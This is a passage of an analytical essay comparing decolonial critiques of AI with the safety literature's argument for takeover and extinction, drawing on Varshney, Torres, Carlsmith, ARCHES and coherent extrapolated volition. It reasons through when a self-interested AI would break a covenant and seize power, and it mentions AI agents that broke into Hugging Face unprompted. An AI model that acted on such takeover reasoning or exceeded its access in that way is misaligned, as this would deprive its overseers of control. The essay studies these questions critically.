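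Their alternative also has a problem. A system that rejects its assigned goals is misaligned by the usual definition. Such a rejection would be welcome if the system's judgement were better than its developers', as when a company orders something cruel. But the developers would have to distinguish good dissent from bad, which brings back the detection problem in premise 4.

The outright denial of premise 2 comes from outside decolonial writing. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that the paperclip scenario is highly unrealistic because it assumes an absolute separation between intelligence and values. According to the paper, perception, learning and reasoning evolved, and what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, so evolved intelligence always comes with values. This may well be true of animals. To defeat the orthogonality thesis, it would also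 have to be true of every machine that people could build, including those that no process of survival shaped. The values would also have to be good for humans, because an intelligence that valued its own survival above all else would be close to what Bostrom fears.

A decolonial author may have made a similar argument somewhere. One full-text search for decolonial criticism of orthogonality and instrumental convergence returned nine papers on arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before publication. None was both decolonial and about either thesis. A single search is weak evidence that no such work exists, especially since much decolonial writing appears in books and humanities journals, often in Spanish or Portuguese.

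### Which values, and whose

Decolonial writers say much more about the alignment target. Kush Varshney, a researcher at IBM, uses "alignment" to mean the training and other steps that shape a language model's behaviour once it can produce fluent text. Companies often do this by having people, or another model, judge which of two answers is better. Varshney argues that when companies treat their own Western ethics as correct for everyone, which he calls moral absolutism, they repeat what colonial rulers did to the moral traditions of the peoples they ruled.

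He cites, for example, Anthropic's instruction that a model choose the response that is "more ethical and moral". Few people would object to that, but he asks to whom the model is supposed to be helpful or harmless. He also says that the firms supplying human feedback withhold pay from workers to make them apply the AI company's values instead of their own. He objects that companies state values only as explicit instructions, whereas Hindu traditions often teach right conduct through epics, painting and dance.

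His alternative draws on a Hindu distinction between duties common to everyone and viśeṣa-dharma, the duties that belong to a particular person in a particular situation. A soldier can believe in not harming living beings and still kill enemy soldiers in battle, and a doctor can value truth and still lie to spare a patient from shock. Varshney would build this into software as follows:

1. A developer releases a language model that others can download and change.
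2. A community expresses its values in whatever form it uses, including stories.
3. Engineers turn those values into a small set of adjustments to the model, by a cheap method called LoRA.
4. A controller program chooses which adjustments to apply in each situation, and the community can revise them.

Part of this already exists. Jacaranda Health, an organisation in East Africa, further trained Meta's open model Llama 2 on 322 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of Kiswahili, then trained it to answer questions about health and farming. The rest is harder. Varshney concedes that there are no ready-made tests for harms specific to one context, and that researchers have not settled how to extract values from metaphor.

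All of this concerns which goals a system should have, and it does not make misalignment less likely. If engineers completely solved the problem premise 4 describes, Varshney's complaint would become more urgent, because the system would follow the company's values perfectly. A community that wrote its own values would still need a system that followed them. LoRA changes how a model behaves, but good behaviour in tests does not settle whether premise 4 is true.

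His account of the feedback workers gives some support to premise 4. If workers lose pay for honest disagreement, they will learn to report what the company wants to hear. The model will then learn to match the company's expectations, which may differ from anyone's real judgement about what is good.

Using many sets of values instead of one makes a catastrophe less likely if it requires all the systems to go wrong together, but more likely if one bad system is enough. Suppose that any attempt to give a system good goals has a 5% chance of failing, and that twenty communities each use a system. If all twenty share one attempt, there is a 5% chance that every system has bad goals. With twenty independent attempts, the chance that all of them fail is practically zero, but the chance that at least one fails is about 64%. The average number of systems with bad goals is one in both cases. In Varshney's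 design, the attempts would not be independent, since the communities would adjust the same underlying model and their systems would share its flaws.

Safety writers object more directly that if anyone can change a model, anyone can remove its safeguards. Varshney notes that further training can "undo" alignment. He cites research that found open models add only a negligible risk to what people can already do, and he describes dismantling "paternalistic" arguments about danger as part of decolonisation. The research may have been right about the models of its time, but a stronger model needs a new estimate, and calling the argument paternalistic doesn't provide one. The victims of a misused model could include the communities that asked for open access. Varshney's complaint about authority still has force, because a company that keeps its models closed decides both what is dangerous and what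 is right.

He suggests Hugging Face as an example of such an open library. A shared library of value adjustments would be an attractive target, since anyone who altered it could change the behaviour of many systems at once. OpenAI's agents have already broken into Hugging Face.

Varshney mentions extinction only at the end of the paper, calling it a remote possibility without giving an argument. He adds in a footnote that it is "not obvious" how extinction relates to *brahman* and *ātman*. *Brahman* is the ultimate reality that pervades the universe. *Ātman* is the essence of an individual, which passes through many lives until it escapes the cycle of rebirth and unites with *brahman*. If that is true, the death of every human being might not be the final loss that premise 6 assumes. It might still be a great loss if souls need human lives in which to do their duty and make progress. Varshney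 does not pursue the question, although it goes deeper into premise 6 than most of what critics write about the word "humanity".

Zhang and Lu (2026), in *Beyond Preference Aggregation*, object to a different feature of the target. A simple way to combine what many people want is to add it up:

value of an outcome = (weight of person 1 × how much person 1 wants it) + (weight of person 2 × how much person 2 wants it) + …

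To add up different people's wants, someone has to choose the weights and a common unit. Zhang and Lu mainly argue that the wants themselves come from unequal conditions. In an invented example, a company asks 100 people whether they would rather label violent material for $2 an hour or have no job. Ninety choose the job, so it counts as the preferred option in the sum. If the company had also offered $6 an hour and counselling, all 100 might have chosen that. People answered the first question sincerely, but the company had decided what their options were.

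Zhang and Lu are also wary of the usual remedy of including more cultures. "Global South users" do not share one set of preferences, since a well-paid software engineer and a content moderator in insecure work in the same country live very differently. Treating them as a unit can turn people into objects of representation. This objection also applies to Varshney, who would let application developers tune a model to "their user community", because a hospital's software team may not speak for its patients.

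Instead of adding up people's preferences, Zhang and Lu want more say for the people most exposed to harm from AI, more attention to people's position in the system than to their identity, and solidarity between groups that face similar risks. They describe this approach as a critical lens more than a design blueprint, so it gives engineers no target. They also don't show that every way of adding preferences must fail. Someone defending the idea could try to estimate what people would want under fairer conditions, which is difficult but not obviously impossible.

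Their argument does affect the meaning of "misaligned". If people's values conflict and there is no neutral way to combine them, any system will act against someone's values, however well it works. Misalignment in that sense is unavoidable, but it is different from a system acting against everyone's intentions, and it does not by itself lead to a takeover.

In *African Reasons Why Artificial Intelligence Should Not Maximize Utility*, the philosopher Thaddeus Metz argues specifically against machines that follow utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that produces the greatest balance of good over bad. Drawing on ethical ideas common in sub-Saharan Africa, he argues that utilitarianism cannot make proper sense of human dignity, the rights of groups, putting family first, or self-sacrifice. He expects these values to appeal to people from other traditions too. A machine that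 only counted benefits might violate dignity by humiliating one person to entertain a million, or violate group rights by flooding a small people's land to supply a large city.

AI researchers use "utility" in a different sense from Metz, which may cause confusion. For them it is a number that ranks outcomes by what an agent wants, so a machine could maximise utility in this sense while caring about dignity or about paperclips. Metz argues against utilitarian morality, which leaves open whether machines that pursue other goals would seek power.

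If engineers could follow Metz's advice, though, it might weaken premise 3. A machine that maximizes some quantity can nearly always use more resources, but a machine can usually keep a duty not to humiliate anyone without using extra resources. Metz gives reasons to want a machine with such duties, but whether engineers could build one is again a question for premise 4.

### Kinship in place of mastery

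Varshney, Zhang and Lu, and Metz all discuss what people should make AI do, whereas Lewis, Arista and colleagues (2018), in *Making Kin with the Machines*, ask whether people should be its masters at all. They were replying to a manifesto by Joi Ito, who approved of designing AI around human well-being, which they found too centred on humans. They would rather give AI a place in the circle of relationships that, in many Indigenous traditions, already includes animals, plants and rocks. They stress that there is no single Indigenous view and that they do not speak for their communities.

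Noelani Arista starts from a Hawaiian story about Hāloa, a stillborn child whose body grew into the taro plant. His younger brother, also named Hāloa, tended the plant, which has fed Hawaiians ever since, so people and their food are relatives who look after each other. She writes that present-day AI is a tool or slave that increases its makers' power and wealth, and that this one-sided relationship also upsets the balance among humans.

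Suzanne Kite, writing on Lakota thought, blames what the philosopher Jim Cheney calls an "epistemology of control", the Western habit of seeing humans and non-humans as resources to exploit. She connects this habit with colonisation, capitalism and slavery, and quotes the Dakota philosopher Vine Deloria Jr., who wrote that treating a living thing as a machine requires only brute force and results in slavery.

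None of this answers premise 5, which is about what AI systems could do, because Kite's objection is about how people should treat them. If AI systems are beings with claims on us, keeping them under permanent control might be a serious injustice even if losing control would be dangerous. Someone who accepted both Kite's objection and premise 5 would have a strong reason not to build such systems, but Lewis and colleagues look forward to meeting them.

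Treating AI as kin could make a takeover somewhat less likely, even if the machine is selfish. Deloria describes respect as self-discipline on our side together with covenants that both sides accept. Suppose a successful takeover would give a machine everything it wants and a failed one would give it nothing. If its chance of success is 30%, an attempt would get it 30% of what it wants on average, so it does better with an agreement that secures 40%. If its chance rises to 90%, it does better to seize power. A covenant based on self-interest alone would therefore hold while the machine was weak and fail once it was strong, which is when people would need it. From then on, the covenant would hold only if the machine cared about its human kin.

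Archer Pechawis, who writes as a Plains Cree person, proposes a way to make an advanced AI care. He says that it could easily learn Indigenous languages, and that Cree people could then share their ways of understanding with it and perhaps invite it to ceremonies. He admits that most of the friends he raised the idea with at a dinner party opposed it.

A follower of Bostrom would answer that a machine could learn everything about Cree values without adopting them, just as Häggström thinks a machine could follow every ethical argument without acting on it. One possible reply draws on *nisitohtamowin*, a Cree term for understanding that Pechawis explains as "doing something with what you know". In this sense, a machine that knew what it owed its relatives but didn't act on it would not have understood. The concept joins knowledge and conduct, which the orthogonality thesis separates. But it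 doesn't show that such a machine is impossible, and a safety writer could accept that the machine lacks understanding in the Cree sense and still fear it just as much.

Pechawis has a different fear. "I am not worried about rogue hyper-intelligences going Skynet to destroy humanity," he writes, referring to the machine villain of the *Terminator* films. He expects very powerful AI to work for governments and companies and to act on the values that led to genocide against Indigenous peoples. He gives no reason for thinking rogue systems unlikely, but he does say that an AI system would absorb its developers' cultural assumptions, often without anyone discussing it. If so, the main danger is that AI will be too much like its makers. That danger is compatible with premise 4, because a system could take on its makers' prejudices and still pursue goals they never intended.

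Santos is more pessimistic about using AI for good ends, and recommends two responses. The first is to withdraw from AI. Unrecorded oral knowledge is beyond AI's reach, and communities that rely on it can be "liberated zones", though he expects them to suffer further discrimination in a society that AI dominates. The second is to use the technology against its owners' interests. His example is Papa Reo, a Māori-led project that builds language tools while the community keeps control of its data. But he doubts that such projects will go far, because he finds it hard to imagine how AI "could be turned against its masters".

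He means that oppressed people could hardly turn it against the companies. He does not consider whether an AI system might turn on its masters by itself. Leaving might protect a community from gradually depending on machines for its decisions, but it would help little against a takeover in which machines controlled the surrounding land and water, and not at all against extinction.

### Torres on whether AGI could kill everyone

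Torres, better known for tracing the argument's origins, gives the clearest denial of a premise. In *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?* (Truthdig, 2023), Torres distinguishes two meanings of existential risk. In ordinary speech it means human extinction, which Torres agrees everyone should care about. In the technical sense, it covers anything that would prevent humanity from reaching its long-term potential, which Torres takes to mean colonising space and filling it with digital people. Torres rejects this sense, partly because writers who use it hardly consider what Muslims, Afrofuturists or disabled people might want from the future. Torres therefore accepts premise 6 only when existential risk means extinction.

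Torres offers little argument against premises 1 to 4. The essay briefly summarizes misalignment, and Torres recalls finding the case for a disaster "somewhat convincing" until recently. Torres mainly objects to premise 5, saying nobody has explained plausibly how AGI could kill every human being, including those in Siberia and the Amazon. Bostrom imagined tiny factories, secretly spread around the world, that release nerve gas or mosquito-like robots all at once. Yudkowsky imagined a mild cold that makes people open to suggestion, followed by artificial bacteria that hide in everyone's blood and kill on a single signal. Torres asks where the evidence for these scenarios is.

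Safety writers might reply that a superintelligence would have methods we cannot foresee. Torres answers that this is an appeal to magic, and that if anything is possible, the AGI might just as well spare us. Reasoning about its motives might also fail, because it relies on human frameworks that could be wrong. Such a failure would undermine premises 2 and 3, but it would equally undermine any reassurance that AGI is safe.

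The demand for a mechanism is reasonable, but people can foresee an outcome without foreseeing the steps. A beginner can expect to lose to a chess grandmaster without knowing which moves will do it. Torres could reply that this comparison assumes what is in question, because chess has fixed rules and grandmasters have records, while nobody has seen a contest between humanity and a superintelligence. This objection makes great confidence in extinction hard to defend, but it is much weaker against Carlsmith's premise, which requires only a permanent loss of human power, not nanotechnology or the death of everyone.

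Torres also rejects the reply that even a tiny chance of extinction matters because so much is at stake. By that reasoning, a mugger could get $5 from you by threatening to torture trillions of people in a parallel universe, since you can't be certain that he is lying. Bostrom estimated that 10^58 digital people could exist in the future. If they count, a 1 in 10^40 probability of extinction gives an expected loss of 10^18 lives, more than a hundred million times the present population. If only the eight billion people now alive count, the same probability gives an expected loss of practically zero, but a probability of 1% gives an expected loss of 80 million lives. Torres's objection therefore defeats arguments that rely on hypothetical populations to make up for a minute probability, but not the argument of someone who thinks the probability is 1%, who still has to defend that figure.

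Nothing in this objection to premise 5 is decolonial. A reader could accept it without accepting Torres's claim that Bostrom's hopes for space leave most of humanity out, and vice versa.

### The works and the premises

In the table, a work reframes a premise if it raises a different question about the same subject without denying the claim.

| Work | Premises it denies | Premises it reframes | Premises it leaves untouched |
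|---|---|---|---|
| *Unsocial Intelligence* | None | 1 (capable systems), 2 (orthogonality) | 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| Varshney | None | 4 (misalignment), 6 (the loss) | 1, 2, 3, 5 |
| Zhang and Lu | None | 4 (misalignment) | 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 |
| Metz | None | 4 (misalignment) | 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 |
| Lewis and colleagues | None | 2 (orthogonality), 4 (misalignment), 5 (takeover), 6 (the loss) | 1, 3 |
| Santos | None | 1 (capable systems), 5 (takeover) | 2, 3, 4, 6 |
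| Torres's essay in Truthdig | 5 (takeover), for extinction; 6 (the loss), for lost potential | None | 1, 2, 3, 4 |

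## How safety writers answer the question of whose humanity and whose values

Critics who write about the AI systems themselves mostly ask whose values those systems would follow. Safety writers have asked this too, sometimes without prompting from critics. In 2004, sixteen years before *Decolonial AI*, Yudkowsky explained why programmers with the power to take over the world should not simply impose their own values on it. Safety writers' answers hold up well when the catastrophe is extinction, but are weaker when people survive under an AI that follows someone else's values.

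### "Aligned with whom?"

In the ten-essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, Carlsmith asks how agents with different values should treat one another and when it is right to seek power. One essay describes a familiar exchange in which a critic asks whom an AI system would be aligned with. Yudkowsky's followers reply in frustration that everyone is about to be killed and the critic is thinking about "monkey politics", like someone fighting over a poisoned banana.

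Safety writers reply by distinguishing the problem of getting a system to do what anyone intends from the problem of choosing whose intentions it should follow. A system that nobody can steer serves neither a company in California nor a village in Kenya. In the Hugging Face incident, for example, nobody had told the agents to break in, and it is hard to name a culture whose values they were acting on.

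The two problems are different, but it takes a further argument to show that the first deserves more effort. Imagine a group of people who think there is an 80% chance that AI will stay under someone's control. They also think that, if it does, there is only a 30% chance that whoever controls it will take their interests into account. They score a catastrophe at 0 and a future that includes them at 100, and they must decide how to score a future in which they survive but the system ignores them. Their expected score is

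chance of control × (chance of inclusion × 100 + chance of exclusion × score for exclusion)

The table compares this group with one that has a 90% chance of being included. The last two columns show the effect of raising one of the chances by ten percentage points.

| Group's chance of inclusion | Score for exclusion | Expected score now | With better control | With better inclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
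| 90% | 0 | 72 | 81 | 80 |
| 90% | 50 | 76 | 85.5 | 80 |
| 30% | 0 | 24 | 27 | 32 |
| 30% | 50 | 52 | 58.5 | 56 |

If being ignored is as bad as a catastrophe, the group that doesn't expect to be included does better by working on inclusion. If being ignored is half as good as the best outcome, that group does better by working on control. The group that expects to be included does better by working on control in both cases. A safety writer and a critic could therefore agree on every fact about machines and still disagree about whether "aligned with whom?" is a distraction.

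Carlsmith adds that the question can divide people who need to cooperate, and can encourage rivals to race each other. He compares the situation to *Game of Thrones*, in which an army of the dead threatens the whole realm while one queen stays at home to secure her throne. A common danger is a good reason for people to set their quarrels aside while it lasts, but they can still ask what will happen afterwards. For example, more than a million Indian soldiers served Britain in the First World War, yet in 1919 the colonial government extended its wartime powers to imprison people without trial. Carlsmith thinks the question of human differences is worth asking, and he devotes much of the essay to it.

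### Whether control can come first

The separation reply also suggests an order of work, in which engineers first learn to make a system follow instructions and society then decides who gives them. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, the 2020 research agenda by Andrew Critch of Berkeley and David Krueger of Montreal, gives a reason to doubt there would be time between the two steps.

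Critch and Krueger describe the use of AI as delegation and classify it by the number of parties. In "single/single" delegation, one person, or one institution that acts like a person, hands a task to one system. In "multi/multi" delegation, many people or institutions rely on many systems. Critch and Krueger report that technical research on catastrophic risk had concentrated on the single/single case, partly because it is already hard to make a system do what one person wants.

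They argue that a powerful system would not stay in the single/single case for long, for four reasons:

- Outsiders would want to own or share control of it because it could have such large effects.
- Its creators might fall out over how to use it, especially if they had not expected to succeed.
- The creators could make money by selling copies.
- Other research groups would try to build their own.

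The agenda calls this the multiplicity thesis. If it is right, the question of whose intentions count would become urgent almost as soon as engineers learned to make a system follow anyone's. People would have to settle it while competing for a technology that already existed, and a small community without money or an army would be poorly placed to win a share.

Critch and Krueger do not predict how well people would manage. They cite the 1987 Montreal Protocol as a hopeful precedent, because governments agreed to stop producing the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, 14 years after scientists discovered the problem. They also cite two warnings: the "flash crash" of May 2010, when competing trading programs contributed to a sudden fall in the stock market, and the First World War, when generals' tactics lagged behind their weapons. They recommend preparing for many parties and many systems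 before the need arises. The ozone treaty offers limited reassurance, because 14 years is a long time given how fast AI has changed.

Even the single/single case involves a choice about whose intentions count. Critch and Krueger treat an institution as a single party if it is "sufficiently internally aligned" for a system to treat it as one person, and they say researchers still have to work out when that is reasonable. A company that pays feedback workers only when they apply its values, as Varshney describes, may look like one person from the outside even if the workers want something else.

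How separable the two problems are depends on the kind of work. The agenda distinguishes comprehension (understanding what a system will do), instruction (telling it what to do) and control (regaining command when the usual means fail, for example by shutting it down). Comprehension and control are useful to almost anyone. A ministry in Nairobi and a firm in San Francisco would need much the same knowledge to switch off a dangerous system, although it also matters who has the power to do so. Instruction is harder to separate from values because the feedback that trains a language model to respond to people also trains it to prefer some responses over others.

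### Leaving the definitions for later

Critch and Krueger avoid much of the dispute about values by considering only human extinction, so their agenda needs agreement only that humanity should survive. They choose extinction because it is fairly concrete and nearly everyone wants to prevent it. They explicitly leave out the question of what it means for AI to be "beneficial", because people's preferences are "ill-defined, plastic, and not in universal agreement".

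The agenda argues that humans could not survive most possible future states of the Earth, so a very powerful system would probably be deadly unless people worked to make it safe. That argument applies to everyone, because human bodies need much the same air, water and temperatures everywhere. For extinction, then, it is a good answer to the charge that "humanity" really means a few people.

The agenda also leaves open the question "What constitutes a human?" Critch and Krueger ask whether humanity would be extinct if digital copies of human minds survived and biological people did not. Wynter's similar-sounding question is why some biological people have not counted as fully human, and postponing the question about digital copies does not address it.

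Postponement also leaves some bad futures outside the agenda, including one in which everyone lives but almost nobody has any power, and the permanently flawed future that Singh and Vale describe. Critch and Krueger say that leaving a subject out does not mean they consider it unimportant. They also give a reason not to postpone for too long. As AI grows more powerful, they write, ethical problems in how people govern it could become matters of survival, just as badly governed institutions already endanger the public. On that view, a dispute over who benefits could become part of the danger they study.

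Carlsmith makes a similar distinction in his essay on "Clippy", a nickname for an imaginary AI system whose only goal is to make paperclips. One worry is that such a system will kill people, steal from them and overthrow their governments. Another is that it will gain power and fill the future with things people find worthless. Safety writers often treat both as the result of "wrong values", but he thinks they raise different moral questions. Nearly every society forbids murder and theft, but it is much less clear who is entitled to decide what happens in the distant future.

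The first worry, that AI will kill everyone, doesn't depend on a particular philosophy. Carlsmith points out that fundamentalist Christians, deep ecologists, and people with no interest in philosophy can all share it. Only the second worry requires an account of whose values should shape the future.

### Starting from everyone alive

Yudkowsky's best-known attempt at such an account is coherent extrapolated volition. "Extrapolated" here means worked out from what people want now to what they would want under better conditions. As Carlsmith summarises it, the proposal has four steps:

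1. Begin with all the people who are now alive.
2. Work out what each of them would want if they were "idealized", which roughly means better informed and more thoughtful.
3. Find the points on which these idealised people would want the same things.
4. Have the AI system do those things.

Yudkowsky intends this only for an extremely advanced system whose developers are extremely confident that they can give it a complicated goal. The proposal therefore assumes that they have already solved the problem in premise 4. Carlsmith treats it mainly as a thought experiment about what a small group ought to do with enormous power.

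One of Yudkowsky's reasons is that people can be mistaken about values. If the ancient Greeks could have fixed the values of the future, they might have imposed some that they would have rejected had they understood more. This gives programmers a reason to ask what they would want on reflection, but not to consult anyone else. For that, Yudkowsky appeals to fairness, "not being a jerk" and the wish that other people would do the same in the programmers' place. He also mentions the practical advantages of cooperation and the arrogance of acting as though one had been chosen to settle humanity's destiny.

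These reasons answer much of the decolonial complaint. They would apply equally to programmers in Lagos and California, and they do not depend on some people being more rational than others. The proposal includes the whole species, not just Man. It also answers part of Zhang and Lu's point about preferences formed under unequal conditions, because idealised people would know about better options than the ones a company had offered them.

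But starting from the living gives no weight to peoples that conquest, disease and forced removal destroyed, and little to those they reduced to small minorities. A people of 10,000 is 1/800,000 of the world's population. Yudkowsky's reasons of fairness apply to individuals and leave open whether a people that others nearly wiped out should have more weight than its numbers give it.

The third step may protect small groups, depending on how much agreement it requires. If nearly everyone must agree, a small group could block actions it opposes, but the system might do very little. If a majority is enough, the system could do a great deal, but the majority could always outvote the small group. Suppose 60 of 100 idealised people want to abolish ageing, and 40 believe that death is a proper part of life. Under the stricter rule, the system leaves ageing alone, which is closer to what the 40 wanted,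 though the 60 could still do the research themselves. The choice of rule therefore partly decides the result, and the programmers would have to make it before consulting anyone.

### Whose idea of reflection?

A follower of Santos or Varshney could raise a more basic objection to the second step, because "idealizing" a person requires a theory of how people become wiser. In an October 2024 lecture at Stanford, Carlsmith explained reflection by describing how analytic philosophers collect their moral intuitions, try to make them coherent, and revise them as they learn more. The method is respectable but belongs to a particular academic tradition. The Hindu and Cree teaching that Varshney and Pechawis describe works differently. People who grew wiser by performing a ceremony or caring for relatives might end up with different values from people who grew wiser by removing inconsistencies.

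A defender could answer that each person's values should be extrapolated by whatever method that person thinks best. But if a man thinks wisdom means never questioning his leader, a system that uses his method will reproduce his present opinions, and one that corrects him will apply someone else's idea of good reflection.

If all decent ways of reflecting led people to much the same values, the choice between them would matter little. The objection succeeds only if people would end up with very different values.

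There is little evidence on whether people would converge on the same values. Carlsmith calls the idea that they would a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". In its favour, people have similar bodies, genes and brains and learn from their cultures in similar ways. Against it, he cites the essayist Scott Alexander, who argues that moral systems agree about ordinary cases because people designed them to fit those cases. Under nearly all of them, giving to charity is good and stealing from the poor is wrong, but they lead to wildly different conclusions when applied without limit. Alexander compares them to railway lines that share several stations and then run to opposite ends of the region.

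Carlsmith's other examples involve people with very similar backgrounds. Classical utilitarians, who want as much pleasure as possible, may read the same blogs and reason in the same style as negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering. Yet with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians would prefer it empty. Yudkowsky thinks the future would lose all its value if people spent it repeating one perfect experience or living in a simulation, but some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with such futures.

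These cases are extreme and the people in them atypical, but they suggest that the decolonial objection is too narrow if it concerns only differences between cultures. A procedure that treated every culture's way of reflecting as equally good would still face disagreement within each culture, a point Zhang and Lu make about people in the Global South.

Deep disagreement also does not make all outcomes equally bad. Carlsmith expects that a great many people, if given such power, would produce a much better future than a paperclip maximiser. A procedure biased towards one way of reflecting might therefore still lead to a future most people could live with. This claim is weaker than Yudkowsky's but easier to defend.

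### Rules for people who go on disagreeing

If people still disagree after reflection, they need a way to live with their differences. Carlsmith thinks safety writers have neglected the political traditions developed for this purpose, especially liberalism, by which he means the protection of individual freedom, property and consent. He imagines a group of people who obey the law, treat their neighbours kindly and spend all their spare money on paperclips. Their neighbours may think this is wasteful, but what the group does in its own backyard is its own business. An agent that wants to rearrange everyone's backyard to suit its own idea of the good has what he calls "meddling preferences".

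Carlsmith then supposes that the group grows richer and more numerous by entirely fair means until it controls most of the resources of the future, while everyone else remains safe and comfortable. He would still regard turning nearly everything within reach into paperclips as a catastrophic waste of potential, but he thinks it is a very different kind of wrong from killing people and taking their property. He adds that distant galaxies are not "ours" in any meaningful sense, despite transhumanist talk of "our cosmic endowment".

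Torres objects that writers on existential risk treat the colonisation of space as something humanity is owed. Carlsmith takes the risk seriously but denies that space belongs to humanity, which is an important concession to critics of premise 6. He still cares a great deal about what happens to it.

Liberal rules are also open to decolonial criticism, and Carlsmith himself says they are not a neutral arbiter. They protect people's boundaries but leave open how those boundaries were set. English colonists in North America defended taking land partly by saying its inhabitants were not farming it properly. This is a clear case of a meddling preference, so Carlsmith's principle condemns the seizure. It gives less guidance on what the colonists' descendants now owe, though the dispossessed can draw an argument from it, because the freedom to make paperclips covers only ethically acquired resources.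 He acknowledges that philosophers have not agreed on when a thing becomes someone's.

He compares a fair contest over the galaxies to two countries racing to settle "currently-uninhabited territory", which raises a similar difficulty. The comparison works only if the territory is empty, and the people who want to settle it are poor judges of that. British authorities treated Australia as land that belonged to nobody, although Aboriginal peoples had lived there for tens of thousands of years.

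Liberal rules also have practical advantages, such as avoiding conflict, but Carlsmith notes that these often depend on the parties having roughly comparable power. Colonised peoples usually had much less power than their colonisers, and liberal government in Britain and France lasted for generations alongside empires that denied the same freedoms to their subjects. This suggests that liberal values at home do not reliably restrain a state abroad once it is much the stronger party. Carlsmith hopes there will be a period when humans and AI systems have similar enough power to make agreements worthwhile, but any such agreement would have to hold after that period ended.

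Yudkowsky's procedure consults only humans. Carlsmith objects that if some existing AI systems have interests that matter morally, the reasons for consulting all humans seem to apply to those systems too. Leaving them out merely because they are not human would be prejudice, and if having different values were a reason to leave them out, it would be a reason to leave out many humans as well.

That argument is hard to reject, but it could harm the people decolonial critics want to protect. If 72 billion AI systems were counted equally with eight billion humans, a people of 10,000 would fall from one part in 800,000 of the total to one part in eight million. Carlsmith concedes that the details become difficult very quickly. Lewis and colleagues also want to include AI, but as kin, with duties on both sides, and a duty to a small people does not shrink as more kin are included.

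### Whether safety writers want too much control

In his Stanford lecture, Carlsmith also criticises the thinking behind much writing on AI risk. He starts with what he calls "deep atheism", a mistrust of both nature and intelligence. On this view, we have no reason to expect the universe to produce good things on its own, and cleverer agents will not become kinder, which is the orthogonality thesis in another form. He adds the claim that value is fragile, so a powerful agent whose values are even slightly wrong will create a worthless future. Anyone who believes both claims has a reason to want agents with exactly the right values to control the future, and each person will naturally take those values to be their own.

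According to Carlsmith, the reasoning that treats AIs as a threat would also make people regard their friends, or even their mothers, as threats to everything worthwhile. He thinks writers on AI risk tend to overlook this because they treat humanity as having a single set of values, "team humanity versus the AIs". He doesn't attribute the conclusion to Yudkowsky, but he thinks the reasoning leads toward it unless someone supplies a reason to stop, such as evidence that human values converge.

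Carlsmith's point is close to Wynter's complaint that one kind of person has been taken to represent humanity as a whole. He reaches it by following the logic of the safety writers' own ideas, without asking about their race, wealth or history, which makes it harder for them to dismiss as a personal attack.

Carlsmith also warns against the temptation to conclude from this criticism that the risk from AI is unreal because belief in it could justify frightening behaviour. He says a claim can be true and still be open to abuse. He wants people to take the danger seriously while relying on tolerance, respect and fair dealing to limit what they do about it. This replies to the kind of argument Ali makes, which starts from the interests that fear of AI serves, although Carlsmith does not mention Ali.

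A related worry is about shaping the values of future generations. The Christian writer C. S. Lewis argued that people who try to do this without believing in objective moral truth must be tyrants. Carlsmith mostly disagrees. He thinks that causing one person to exist instead of another is different from brainwashing someone who already exists. In the lecture he adds that rational debate is an acceptable way to change people's values, but brainwashing is not.

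Colonial schools show how hard this distinction can be to apply. They taught children to read and reason while also teaching them to rank English above their own languages. Many of the teachers presumably believed they were educating their pupils. An AI tutor that taught millions of children could pass on a similar ranking without anyone intending to brainwash them.

Carlsmith rarely brings colonial history into these arguments, even where it would help him. In the opening essay, he explains that his "Other" does not mean "colonized, subaltern, oppressed" ("subaltern" is a term from postcolonial theory for people shut out of power). He means other than oneself, as nature, a friend or a partner is. The clarification is reasonable, since he wants to write about wonder and love as well as fear, but it sets aside a large body of writing on what happens when a powerful group meets people it regards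 as different. In a later essay, he illustrates a violated boundary with Hitler watching German soldiers march into Poland.

The lecture's treatment of Indigenous thought is similarly limited. Carlsmith recommends an attitude he calls "green", after a colour in the card game *Magic: The Gathering*, which involves humility and respect for what one does not control. The associations he lists include environmentalism, hippies, Yoda and "stereotypes of Native Americans". He acknowledges that the last are stereotypes, but names no Indigenous thinker. Vine Deloria Jr.'s account of respect as self-discipline joined to mutual covenants would suit his purpose well. It is also relevant to the opening essay, where Carlsmith wonders whether being "children of the universe" makes humans and AI systems kin, and whether the AI systems would "bow back". He describes Timothy Treadwell, who lived among grizzly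 bears and spoke of his love for them until one killed and ate him. Deloria's covenants require two parties that will keep them, and Treadwell's death illustrates the danger of relying on such a covenant when only one party will.

### Why direct replies are rare

None of these answers is a reply to a decolonial critic of AI. Yudkowsky's proposal is much older than that literature, and Critch and Krueger's agenda appeared in June 2020, the same year as *Decolonial AI*. Carlsmith wrote later, but in his summary of the series he examines the arguments of Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson and C. S. Lewis. Hanson complains that safety writers treat AI systems as an alien out-group and want too much control over the future's values. Carlsmith discusses otherness in response to this concern for machines.

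Safety writers and their allies answer critics when the dispute is about an argument's logic or a factual claim. Häggström replied to Müller and Cannon, Brennan replied to Torres, and Swoboda and colleagues answered the claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. The critics often name the people they are criticising. Singh and Vale summarise Bostrom's account of misalignment, and Schuster and Woods work through his typology of disasters. Safety writers have also thought a good deal about whose values would prevail, but less in conversation with the people who press that question hardest.

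Separate professional circles may be part of the reason, as Roytburg and Miller found that safety and ethics researchers seldom write papers together.

Their data are a poor guide to this silence, however, because they cover conference papers, whereas Carlsmith published his essays on his own website and on forums. Co-authorship is also an odd way to measure engagement between people who disagree, since they rarely write papers together, even when they have read each other carefully. It would be more direct to count how often each side cites the other and check whether each citation discusses an argument or only mentions it.

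## Colonial conquest as a model of AI takeover

Safety writers and decolonial critics seldom answer each other, but both draw on the history of European conquest. Decolonial critics treat it as the start of an order that still exists; Ali, for example, dates "the world" from 1492. Some safety writers use it as evidence for premise 5, that misaligned AI systems could take control of human affairs and keep it. They compare AI to the Spaniards and humanity to the Aztecs, and so ask readers in rich countries to imagine themselves as the colonised.

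### Three conquests

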